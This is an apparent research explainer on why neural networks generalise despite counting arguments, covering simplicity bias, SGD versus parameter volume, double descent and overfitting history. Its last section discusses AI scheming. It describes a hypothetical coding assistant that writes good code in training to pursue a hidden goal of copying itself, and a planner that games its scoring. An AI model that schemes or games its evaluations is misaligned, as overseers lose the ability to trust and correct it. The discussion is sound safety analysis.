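Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that not every marked preference for simple functions is enough for a network to generalise well. They used the functions of seven on/off inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had sampled, but with a ten-layer tanh network. They chose tanh because the spread of the initial weights, σ, then controls how strongly random parameters favour simple functions, and they varied σ from 1 to 8. For each target function, they trained the network from 1,000 different starting points on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested it on the other 64.

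On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made far more errors than those with σ = 1, but on very complex targets both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly from the functions that fitted the training data necessarily scored no better than chance. With σ = 1 the most common result was usually simpler than the target, while with σ = 8 the results were typically more complex.

What makes this surprising is that the σ = 8 network still favours simplicity enormously. By Mingard and colleagues' estimate, its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The trouble is that there are so many complex functions. The number with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Suppose random parameters give each of them a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), where a measures the strength of the preference. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is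 then proportional to

2ᴷ · 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

If a = 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If a = 0.9, the functions of 100 bits are together 256 times as probable as those of 20 bits, although each one is far less probable than a 20-bit function. If a = 0.5, they are together about a trillion times as probable. Mingard and colleagues found nearly equal totals across levels for σ = 1 and totals weighted heavily towards complex functions for σ = 8.

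So the counting argument has some force even against a biased learner, because a preference for simplicity has to be strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues confirmed this by discarding all functions above a chosen complexity. The uniform picker then did best when this ceiling equalled the complexity of the target, and its error grew steadily as the ceiling rose. Raising the ceiling barely affected the network with σ = 1, because it rarely returned complex functions anyway.

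The researchers could not calculate all of these quantities for images, but the pattern was similar. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made more errors as σ or the number of layers increased. The researchers could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than it was at σ = 1, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

Changing σ alters both the parameter volumes of functions and the point where training starts. *Neural Redshift* separates these effects with a test in which gradient descent trains an architecture that favours simple functions, starting from weights that already compute a complex one. Training did not lead to complex solutions, which suggests that, at least in this test, the architecture mattered more than the starting function.

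*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual preference for simple functions is the best one by letting a program design the activation function. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. For classifying images, the gain over ReLU was slight, and a search that started from ReLU ended near GELU, a widely used smoothed version. But when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number (7.0 for a seven, say) instead of picking a category, the designed activation functions were clearly better, and networks using them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the designed activation functions closed the gap. The usual components therefore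 suit some tasks well and are mediocre at others, which is a milder problem than the counting argument predicts.

### Does gradient descent follow the volumes?

One can find out what gradient descent adds to random search by comparing the functions that each method returns, as well as their accuracies.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this with networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, so that each function could be represented by a list of 100 predicted labels. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists. They trained the network a million times from different initial weights and recorded how often each list occurred. For comparison, they sampled a million lists with probability proportional to each list's estimated parameter volume.

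The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. Under both methods, the same few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the results. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the volume estimate. If every list is counted equally, only about one in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer. The frequencies agreed similarly well for several other optimisers, and on photographs of clothing and film reviews.

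The agreement was not perfect. On a small set of radar measurements, networks trained with the Adam optimiser had an error of 4.59%, compared with 5.41% for the volume estimate. Changing the optimiser or the number of examples it processes at a time also shifted the frequencies somewhat. The researchers call these effects second-order, and they are small compared with the distance from chance.

However, the volume estimate has two weaknesses. Random search is impractical with 10,000 images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. In the main experiment, they also treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and conditioned on outputs close to those values, which is stricter than requiring outputs on the correct side of zero. The result therefore supports a close link between gradient descent and an idealised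 volume, but the differences could be larger in finite networks.

Pakman and colleagues found larger differences in their finite networks. On handwritten digits, where chance is 10%, their basic architecture gave these figures.

| Training images | Typical fit by volume | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
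| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

They conclude that the advantage shrinks because the gap in percentage points does, but the last column gives a different impression. With 600 images, a typical fit by volume made more than twice as many mistakes as gradient descent, a worse ratio than with 30. The same holds for their deeper and wider networks on digits, but on clothing the ratio fell between 30 and 600 images for all three networks. So it isn't clear that gradient descent becomes unimportant with more data, even though volume alone then gives respectable accuracy.

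Any contribution gradient descent makes to generalisation does not seem to come from randomness. Practitioners usually compute each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. In 16 of Pakman and colleagues' 18 comparisons, using all the examples at every step gave higher average accuracy, though often by less than the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues trained one image network with 13 optimisers, two of which did not use gradients, and every version generalised far better than their linear model.

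In one setting, the matrix factorisation that Alexander and colleagues studied, whether the learner generalises depends on the optimiser. The learner uses a product of matrices to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. In their experiments it had 25 entries and rank one, and the learner saw 15 measurements. As width (the size of the matrices in the middle of the product) grows, the entries of a randomly drawn product become independent of one another. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix, and random search does no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights recovered the matrix well at every width tested, with either tanh or no activation function.

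The same independence made the claim true under the uniform count over functions, but here it comes from the parameters. Depth removes this independence because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. In a deep enough model, the parameter volume alone therefore favours the right kind of answer.

Very wide networks did so well in the comparison on digits because a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for images that share many bright pixels, as two pictures of a seven do. The proof for matrices instead treats each column as a network's response to an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Two such inputs have no 1 in common, and with the activation functions that the theorem covers, a wide random network responds to them independently. Parameter volume therefore makes seen inputs informative about unseen ones only when the architecture responds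 to both in related ways.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a theory that could accommodate both findings. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material and argue that, for reasonable settings, gradient descent settles into the volume distribution, adjusted for which regions it can reach. They report supporting experiments. Volume alone leaves out that adjustment, and in the matrix problem an optimiser that starts from small weights can end up somewhere quite untypical.

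### Switching explicit regularisation off

Before 2017, many people would have credited explicit regularisation with preventing overfitting. Three methods were standard for image networks. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted crops.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues tested how much regularisation contributes to generalisation. A version of the image network Inception reached about 89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and weight decay, and about 86% with neither. Nearly all of the difference came from augmentation. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, removing augmentation, weight decay and dropout lowered accuracy from about 78% to about 60%, which is still far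 above the 0.1% expected by chance.

Augmentation, unlike the other two, is closer to extra data than to a general preference among hypotheses. Adding a shifted photograph of a cat with the label "cat" supplies the label of an input that was not in the original training set. Peleg and Hein used neither augmentation nor weight decay, and gradient descent still did well in their test with 16 images.

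In their best-known experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, then trained the same network in the same way as on the true labels. It fitted all 50,000 random labels, with what Mingard and colleagues describe as a relatively moderate increase in computational effort. Its test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance level.

The network could represent a huge number of functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so a lack of bad options cannot explain its success with true labels. The same architecture, optimiser and initial weights that generalised from true labels failed completely with random ones, so none of them guarantees generalisation by itself, and they work because they match the target. "Understanding deep learning (still) requires rethinking generalization", the paper's 2021 update, kept the same conclusion.

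### Double descent and small weights

If explicit regularisation isn't what keeps large networks from overfitting, something else must determine which fit they learn. The clearest account comes from double descent, a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019). As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, which is the textbook pattern. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again.

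Linear models show how this happens, and *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) gives exact formulas. Suppose each input has 60 features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the true label is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 0.04. The squared true weights sum to 1, with 0.4 split equally among the first five features and 0.6 shared among the other 55. A learner has n = 40 examples and uses only the first p features. Let b² be the sum of the squared true weights of the features it uses, and let s² be the same sum for the features it leaves out, plus the noise variance.

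With p at most 38, the learner picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data, and its expected squared error on new data is

s² · [1 + p/(n − p − 1)].

With p of 42 or more, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly. If the learner picks the one with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights), its expected error is

b² · (1 − n/p) + s² · [1 + n/(p − n − 1)].

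| Features used | Expected squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 38 | 10.9 |
| 42 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.46 |

Near 40 features, only about one setting of the weights fits the examples, and those weights must be huge to reproduce the noise. With 60 features there are far more bad fits, but some fits have much smaller weights, and the minimum-norm rule selects the best of these. Adding parameters therefore improves the selected solution even though it also adds bad ones.

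The error on new data depends on that rule. With 60 features and 40 examples, we can add to the solution any vector z at right angles to all 40 training inputs without changing the predictions on the training data. If z points in a random direction, the expected error on new data rises by the squared length of z. As with c in the polynomial example, the error therefore depends on the range from which the learner draws z.

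Gradient descent applies the rule implicitly if the weights start at zero. For squared error, each step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination. The only fitting solution of that form is the one with the smallest norm. If the weights start elsewhere, training doesn't change the part of the starting weights at right angles to the training inputs. In the example, this part accounts for a third of the starting weights' squared length on average, so random starting weights with a squared length of 30 would add about 10 to the error and cancel the whole benefit of the second descent. A very small amount of weight decay, given enough time, would remove this part and restore the benefit.

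Here a learner needs only one of the initial weights and weight decay, since each can replace the other. Neural networks are not linear, so the result doesn't carry over exactly. But it fits with Peleg and Hein's finding that large starting weights spoil gradient descent, and it may partly explain why weight decay made so little difference on CIFAR-10. A small norm also helps only to the extent that it suits the target. If none of the 60 features predicted the label, the solution with the smallest norm would be useless.

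### Networks trained to fail

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit wrong labels. It remained possible that solutions which fit the *right* training labels and fail elsewhere are so remote that gradient descent could never get to them. Huang and colleagues went looking for such solutions. Alongside the training set they used a second set of examples from the same distribution, and they trained the network to label the first correctly and the second incorrectly. If β is the weight on the second task, the network minimises

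(1 − β) · (loss on the training set) + β · (loss on the second set with the labels reversed).

They tried this on photographs of house numbers, where random guessing would be 10% accurate. Ordinary training and training with the extra term both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but test accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with the extra term. The architecture, initial weights and other settings were identical. On the Swiss roll, a small two-class problem, they stopped ordinary training at regular intervals and searched for failing solutions from each stopping point. They always found one close by, with near-perfect training accuracy and test accuracy below 53%, whereas ordinary training went on to reach 98.5% test accuracy.

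The same optimiser can therefore reach solutions that fail to generalise, but it needed many extra examples with reversed labels to do so. The experiment gives little evidence of how often training would find such solutions without those examples.

Huang and colleagues attribute the avoidance of failing solutions to volume. They measured the region around each solution in which the training loss stays low, and found that the regions around failing solutions were narrower. In a space with many dimensions, a modest difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, a region 10% narrower in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of about 10¹²³⁰⁰.

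*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared volumes only on the Swiss roll and house-number datasets. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the test to subsets of MNIST (6,000 examples) and CIFAR-10 (5,000 examples). Solutions trained on additional mislabelled examples typically occupied much less volume than ordinary ones, and adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set made a noticeable difference. These local volumes don't show how many failing regions there are. For small networks, the estimates by Pakman and colleagues are evidence against a hidden majority of failing settings, because they cover all settings within a range of accuracies, wherever those settings lie.

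### Where the method is robust and where it is fragile

On standard image tasks, models still generalise after most changes to the optimiser and without explicit regularisation. The drop in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 18 points on ImageNet, and accuracy stays far above chance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that methods similar to a working one usually fail.

Generalisation depends more on the architecture. Removing the architecture's preference for simple functions, or choosing a target that doesn't suit this preference, can cause generalisation to fail even with gradient descent unchanged. Initial weights are somewhere in between in importance. They matter a lot for tanh networks and linear models, but can matter little when other components already favour simple solutions. The matrix problem suggests that no single ranking of the components holds in every case, because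 either a deep architecture or gradient descent from small weights is enough there, while a wide architecture with random search has neither.

The claim about almost all learning algorithms is therefore false for tasks like recognising digits if the measure μ keeps a standard architecture and varies the optimiser, batch size and regularisation over their usual ranges. The answer could be different if μ also varied the architecture freely. The experiments altered one or two components of networks that already worked, and none drew an architecture at random from all those someone could write down.

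## Whether methods chosen because they work are evidence against the claim

The networks in those experiments already worked before anyone altered them, and a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* based an objection on that kind of fact. The commenter wrote that training a neural network well isn't trivial, and that the first attempts probably went wrong in various ways, including overfitting. People then worked hard to find techniques that avoid the problem, so the fact that networks generalise now doesn't show that overfitting was the wrong thing to expect beforehand.

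Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A fair objection is that people kept these methods because they were useful. If researchers try many methods and keep those that generalise, the methods in use will generalise however rare such methods are. Belrose and Pope also report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, even though they can express more bad functions. A footnote limits this to networks that use a particular scheme that people designed for adjusting the initial weights and the size of the training steps to the width.

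Suppose almost all algorithms fail to generalise and researchers keep the exceptions. Let s be the share of researchers' candidate methods that generalise. If they test N independent candidates, the chance that at least one generalises is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. With N = 10,000, this chance varies with s as follows.

| Share of candidates that generalise | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|
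| 1 in 2 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10⁸⁷ | about 1 in 10⁸³ |

A working method is almost certain to turn up whether half of the candidates generalise or only one in a thousand, so we can't tell from its existence which is true without knowing how many candidates failed. The commenter is right about that much. The last row, which corresponds to the uniform count over algorithms, is different.

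### Ten thousand test items

Take a holdout set of 10,000 items with two labels, half of the items having each label, so that giving the same answer every time scores 50%. An algorithm drawn from the uniform count gets each item right with probability one half, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it scores 60% or more is at most

exp(−2 × 0.1² × 10,000) = exp(−200) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷.

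A score of 60% would be poor for most practical purposes. But if ten billion people had each tested a billion such algorithms every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of those algorithms had reached 60% would be below 10⁻⁵⁰.

This calculation assumes that researchers don't use the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones, but in practice they do. Someone could start with random answers to the 10,000 items, change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. About half of the changes would help, so getting from 50% to 60% would take only about 2,000 attempts. But this person would only have copied labels from the holdout set, and the score would fall back to 50% on 10,000 fresh items. The probability of 10⁻⁸⁷ still applies to items that played no part in the search, whatever search method was used.

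The methods people use work on fresh items, so designers must draw their candidates from a source that favours generalisation far more than the uniform count does. But such a source could be 10⁸⁰ times better than the uniform count and still produce failures almost every time. The arithmetic excludes the last row of the table but doesn't show which of the other rows is closest to the truth.

### Two early learners that needed little tuning

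The history of machine learning gives some idea of how hard people had to look for methods that work. The nearest-neighbour method is about as simple as a learning algorithm can be. It stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. The only thing to tune is the measure of similarity.

We can measure how similar two lamp settings are by counting the switches that differ. A setting with one switch on differs from "all off" in one switch and from "all on" in two, so the method predicts that the lamp stays dark. With two switches on, it predicts light. It therefore returns the rule "at least two" from two examples and gets all six untried settings right. If the true rule were "an odd number", it would get all six wrong.

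Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a general result about this method in 1967. Let R be the lowest error that any rule could achieve, given the noise in the labels. With two labels, the error of the nearest-neighbour method approaches a limit of at most

2R(1 − R)

as the number of training examples grows. With enough examples, the nearest stored input is almost identical to the new one, so the two inputs have nearly the same chance of each label. If the less likely label has probability r there, the two labels differ with probability 2r(1 − r). The average of r over all inputs is R, and any variation in r can only lower the average of 2r(1 − r). So if the best possible error is 5%, the nearest-neighbour method ends up at 9.5% or less. Random networks that fit noisy labels had a similar formula.

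The theorem doesn't give the number of examples this takes, and for some targets it takes far too many. Under the odd-number rule, every setting has the opposite label to those that differ from it by one switch. Somebody using this method who had tried every setting but one would still get the last one wrong, however many switches there were.

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is an ancestor of today's neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs and chooses a label according to whether the sum is positive. The weights start at zero. Whenever the perceptron mislabels a training example, it adds that example's input to the weights or subtracts it, depending on the correct label. It goes through the examples repeatedly until it makes no more mistakes. Even the size of the corrections needs no tuning, because changing it only multiplies all the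 weights by the same positive number, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

Suppose some perceptron could separate the two labels perfectly, with every input at a distance of at least d from the boundary, and suppose no input is longer than L. A standard theorem says that training then makes at most (L/d)² corrections. This also limits the error on new inputs. Draw n + 1 examples at random and train on all of them. Any example that never caused a correction could have been left out without changing the result, and the trained perceptron labels it correctly. So if we leave out each example in turn and test on it, at most (L/d)² of the n + 1 tests can fail. The expected error on a new input after n examples is therefore at most

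(L/d)² / (n + 1).

If L is ten times d, 9,999 examples reduce the expected error to 1% or less. The condition on the data is strong, and no perceptron can compute the odd-number rule.

Neither method has a component designed to prevent overfitting. Both fit their training data exactly under ordinary conditions, and they generalise when the target suits them.

### Early learners that did overfit

Other simple methods behaved more as the commenter supposed. According to Belrose and Pope, people commonly assumed before the rise of deep learning that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. Polynomials gave them good reason to think so, as an example Carl Runge published in 1901 shows. It uses the smooth curve 1/(1 + 25x²), whose height stays between 0 and 1. Over the range from −1 to 1, the polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points on this curve is wrong by up to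 1.9. Increasing the number of points to 21 raises the largest error to about 60.

The large errors are near the ends of the range, though. Over roughly the middle 70% of the range, the polynomials get closer to the curve as the number of points increases. A method that chose random values between the data points would not improve anywhere.

Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, are a milder case. If a tree grows until every final group contains only one label, it fits the training data perfectly, including any wrong labels. If a small share of the labels is wrong and the tree otherwise groups the inputs correctly, its error on new noisy labels is a little under twice the lowest possible, much like that of the nearest-neighbour method. Practitioners responded by pruning, or cutting off branches that do not improve predictions on held-out data. But random forests,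 which became popular after 2001, average the predictions of many unpruned trees and often do very well.

People did encounter overfitting and invent remedies for it. In these cases, though, overfitting caused a lot of avoidable error, whereas the counting argument predicts accuracy no better than chance.

These four examples are not a fair sample, since the perceptron and the nearest-neighbour method are in the textbooks because they worked. If only one candidate in a thousand generalised, there would still be about a 10% chance of finding one within the first hundred attempts. Early success with such simple methods suggests that more than one in a thousand generalise, but this evidence is modest because nobody knows how many attempts were made.

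### What happened to the failures?

Researchers mostly publish the version that worked, and nobody keeps a register of the learning algorithms that people tried and abandoned. The written record therefore makes success look more common than it was.

Some well-documented failures of neural networks were failures to fit the training data, not cases of overfitting. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found in 2015 that an image network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20 layers. Their remedy was the residual connection, which made deep networks easier to train. A good deal of the effort that went into neural networks therefore went into getting them to fit their data, so not all of it counts as effort against overfitting.

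An automated search can record how many of its attempts fail. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer write learning algorithms from 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a number. They chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and excluded concepts from machine learning. Each algorithm has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes predictions, and one that changes the memory after receiving the correct label.

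Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues found that they can be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. Their system tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, usually with between 100 and 1,000 processes running for five days. At the top of those ranges, the system would test about four trillion programs, barely enough to find a good one by random sampling.

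This is the best evidence here for the commenter's view, since it shows a plausible source of algorithms, nearly all of which fail. But it supports the original claim less than it seems to, because the figure covers all programs, including those that ignore the labels and so fail even on the training data. The claim concerns algorithms that fit their training data, and a much larger share of those could generalise.

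Under the uniform count, the bound on the probability of scoring 60% keeps falling as the test gets longer, from 10⁻¹² with about 1,400 two-label items to about 10⁻¹²² with 14,000. By contrast, a program that has learned to fit a straight line does as well on the ten-thousandth new case as on the tenth. Even if only one program in 10¹² learns this well, that share need not shrink towards zero as the number of unseen inputs grows.

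Most other automated searches use building blocks that experts designed, and in those search spaces most candidates succeed rather than almost none. Real and colleagues explain that researchers built these spaces to be dense with good solutions, and they cite comparisons in which sophisticated search methods often did only slightly better than random choice. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the spaces are dense because people made them so. This again raises the question of which algorithms to count, since there is no more reason to treat one kind of space than the other as representative of learning algorithms in general.

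Real and colleagues searched their sparse space using evolution rather than random sampling, beginning with empty programs. The search repeatedly picked a random group of programs, copied the best one with a small random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. It discovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. In separate experiments, Real and colleagues started the population from an existing algorithm. When training data were scarce, evolution added operations resembling dropout to it. Overfitting was a real obstacle and selection produced a remedy, much as in the history the commenter imagined, but with a computer in place of the researchers.

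The objection therefore shows that we can't infer that most methods would have generalised from the fact that ours do. It also makes it reasonable for someone who knew nothing about a new learning algorithm to have thought it had a substantial chance of overfitting. It doesn't show that almost all the algorithms people might have written would overfit, because nobody has counted the failures. Nor does it support the uniform count, since no amount of selection from a uniform distribution would have produced methods that work on fresh data.

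### Learning from past problems

Designers may choose methods well because they have learned from past problems what works. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same difficulty then applies to how the designers learned, because learning from past problems is also a learning problem.

Suppose ten lamps each have three switches, and we know the complete wiring of the first nine. The tenth can be wired in 256 ways. If the lamps' wirings can be unrelated, each of those ways gives exactly one sequence of ten lamps that agrees with the nine known ones. So even if all nine light up exactly when at least two switches are on, counting sequences gives no reason to expect the tenth to follow the same rule.

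The general result concerns N problems, each with n inputs and k labels. After we have seen the complete target functions of m problems, k^((N−m)n) sequences of targets remain possible, and each possible function is the next problem's target in k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The proof reuses the count for a single problem, treating each problem's position in the sequence as an input and its whole target function as the label, so there are N inputs and kⁿ labels.

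This is a count over targets, like the no-free-lunch theorem it extends. Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example in which the target stays fixed and the candidates vary, which is closer to the commenter's objection. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Every day the creatures face one number, and only those whose function returns that number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

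If the population starts with all functions in equal proportions, one creature in 6,859 survives the three days. On the fourth day, with a new number, one in 19 of the survivors gets it right. This is the same rate as on the first day, so selection has not improved performance on new numbers.

If one creature in a thousand instead starts with the rule "answer with the same number", and the rest are as before, about 5% of the population survives the first day. After three days, 87% of the survivors have the rule, and 88% of all survivors pass the test on the fourth. If only one in a million started with the rule, 98% of those left after six days would pass the next test. Each test cuts the number of other creatures by a factor of about 19, so creatures with the rule soon become the majority even when they start out this rare. In the uniform starting population, only one creature in 2 × 10²⁴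 has the right rule, and selection isolates these creatures only after all 19 numbers have been tested, when there are no new ones left to predict.

Selection can therefore strengthen a bias towards generalisation but cannot create one from a uniform start. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution did not have a uniform start, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes functions with simple circuits more common from the beginning. For human designers, their explanation is that some methods are easier to reach than others. The success of selected methods is evidence that the source was biased before selection began, whichever explanation is right.

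In a discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, the poster argues that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The proportion of possibilities that have a property is a poor guide to the result once selection acts on that property. Legs are a favourable case, though, because an animal that needs to move constantly tests them.

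### How far a good score reaches

If candidates come from the uniform count, we can't infer anything about a new case from a method's success on its tests. A hypothesis that passed a holdout test is still random on every other input, and the same is true of algorithms. For example, somebody could select an algorithm for its excellent results after training on a certain 50,000 photographs, replace one photograph, train again, and get results no better than chance.

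Actual methods transfer much better than methods selected from a uniform source, which would carry no improvement over to new data. Real and colleagues selected their programs on small two-label tasks taken from CIFAR-10 and set aside its test images for the final evaluation. The improvement over hand-designed methods also appeared on house numbers, clothing and ImageNet photographs.

However, transfer is often incomplete. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks in which AI agents develop learning algorithms. In a typical task, an agent might design a loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and test it on two collections of images. The researchers then use that loss function to train a classifier on a third collection, which the agent has never seen. Algorithms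 often did worse on the unseen collections than on those the agent had used.

Goldie and colleagues compare this to people using validation scores to design methods. Each time someone keeps a change because it raised the score, the method fits the data behind that score a little more closely. Goldie and colleagues criticise several existing benchmarks for testing an algorithm on the same data sets the agent used to develop it, which cannot reveal the problem.

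They also tuned an agent's instructions on different numbers of randomly generated tasks. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks led to better results, both on new tasks of the same kinds and in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning. How much broader selection helps in a new case depends on how closely that case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter, which we cannot determine from past successes alone.

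## Whether the count carries over to goals and untested situations

People also use counting arguments to predict what AI systems will do in untested situations. Belrose and Pope set out to discredit one such argument, which is about scheming. A schemer, in Joe Carlsmith's sense, performs well in training because good performance serves some goal that it can pursue beyond the episode (the stretch of activity that training rewards). Suppose a coding assistant has the goal of getting as many copies of itself running as possible, and can work out that developers change or discard assistants that write bad code. It will write good code in training. An assistant whose only goal is to write good code will do the same, and the two will get the same reward.

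*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes two versions of the argument from Carlsmith's 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. The strict version is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward, and other things equal, gradient descent should select one. The hazy version is that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up a schemer and still get high reward. Unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight.

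Carlsmith prefers the hazy counting argument, though he admits that it is "not especially principled". Its conclusion is also much weaker than "almost all". His report also makes two arguments based on the path training takes. In one, a system picks up a goal that merely correlates with reward, and starts scheming to pursue it once it understands how training works. Refuting the counting arguments would leave these two arguments largely unaffected.

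### Bob's restaurants

Belrose and Pope answer both versions with their parody about overfitting. In their parody of the hazy version, overfitting deserves substantial weight because there are lots of ways to overfit. They say that many machine learning researchers once found this argument appealing, and that the evidence has since shown it to be wrong. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1%.

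Carlsmith replied with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should give a lot of weight to his having picked a Chinese one. We then learn that Bob played golf the week before, when he could have chosen among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our view of the restaurant much. Similarly, he says, it was reasonable to give overfitting a lot of weight before anyone had checked, and the fact that networks generalise doesn't by itself make scheming unlikely. It would if we knew which property of the generalising networks gradient descent favours, and that schemers lack it.

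He is right about that last step, and Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't supply it. But the restaurant example makes counting look more reliable than it is. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because people there often eat Chinese food, so the count is evidence about what diners choose. The number of goals someone can imagine for an AI system has no such connection to training.

Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, most people would give any particular inhabitant a roughly one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make that probability correct. Belrose and Pope don't offer a general theory of such cases. However, people are a natural unit to count when looking for a murderer, and there is no equally natural unit for counting goals.

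The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that the apparent share of friendly goals depends on how one projects complicated minds onto a simpler space of goals, much as Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on a Mercator map. The poster still thinks counting arguments deserve some weight, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow, but less the further the arguments are from how developers train AI systems.

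A commenter there defends the count using the example of a vast language model. Of all the ways to set its weights, he argues, some fraction would give a superintelligent system, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. He gives illustrative odds of one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for a random network. He then raises the chance to about 20% for a network that has learned from human text, and maybe 50% after further training, adding that these were the first numbers that came into his head. Even on his account, the count gives only a starting estimate, which the details of training change enormously.

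### Is there a slot for the goal?

Michael Huemer restricts the principle of indifference to variables that explain the others. This restriction could save the argument about scheming while still ruling out the parody. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, we may count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic in this way. They think it underlies a common picture of AI systems, which Carlsmith describes in his report, where a general "goal-achieving engine" pursues whatever somebody puts into a separate "goal slot".

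Their own view is goal reductionism, which holds that a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that a goal is a summary people give of the resulting behaviour. They defend it on philosophical grounds and also on the empirical ground that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They add that an engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the goal it actually has.

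Even an explicit internal goal does not necessarily describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. If N is small, the plans depend mostly on what the language model tends to write. If N is huge, they expect the planner to find odd plans that fool the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They see no reason for it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

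Belrose and Pope compare goal realists to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because both aims lead to the same snaps when the dots are flies. They reply that the frog has no such precise aim, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They argue that training has the same, easier task.

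Critics objected to the phrase "likely to meet". One commenter pointed out that selection acts only on situations that came up during training, or in the ancestral environment. Another gave the example of human fertility, which has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Selection for reproduction produced people who, in a new environment with contraception and careers, often choose few children or none. A reductionist can describe this without mentioning an inner goal, but the behaviour still differs in the new environment.

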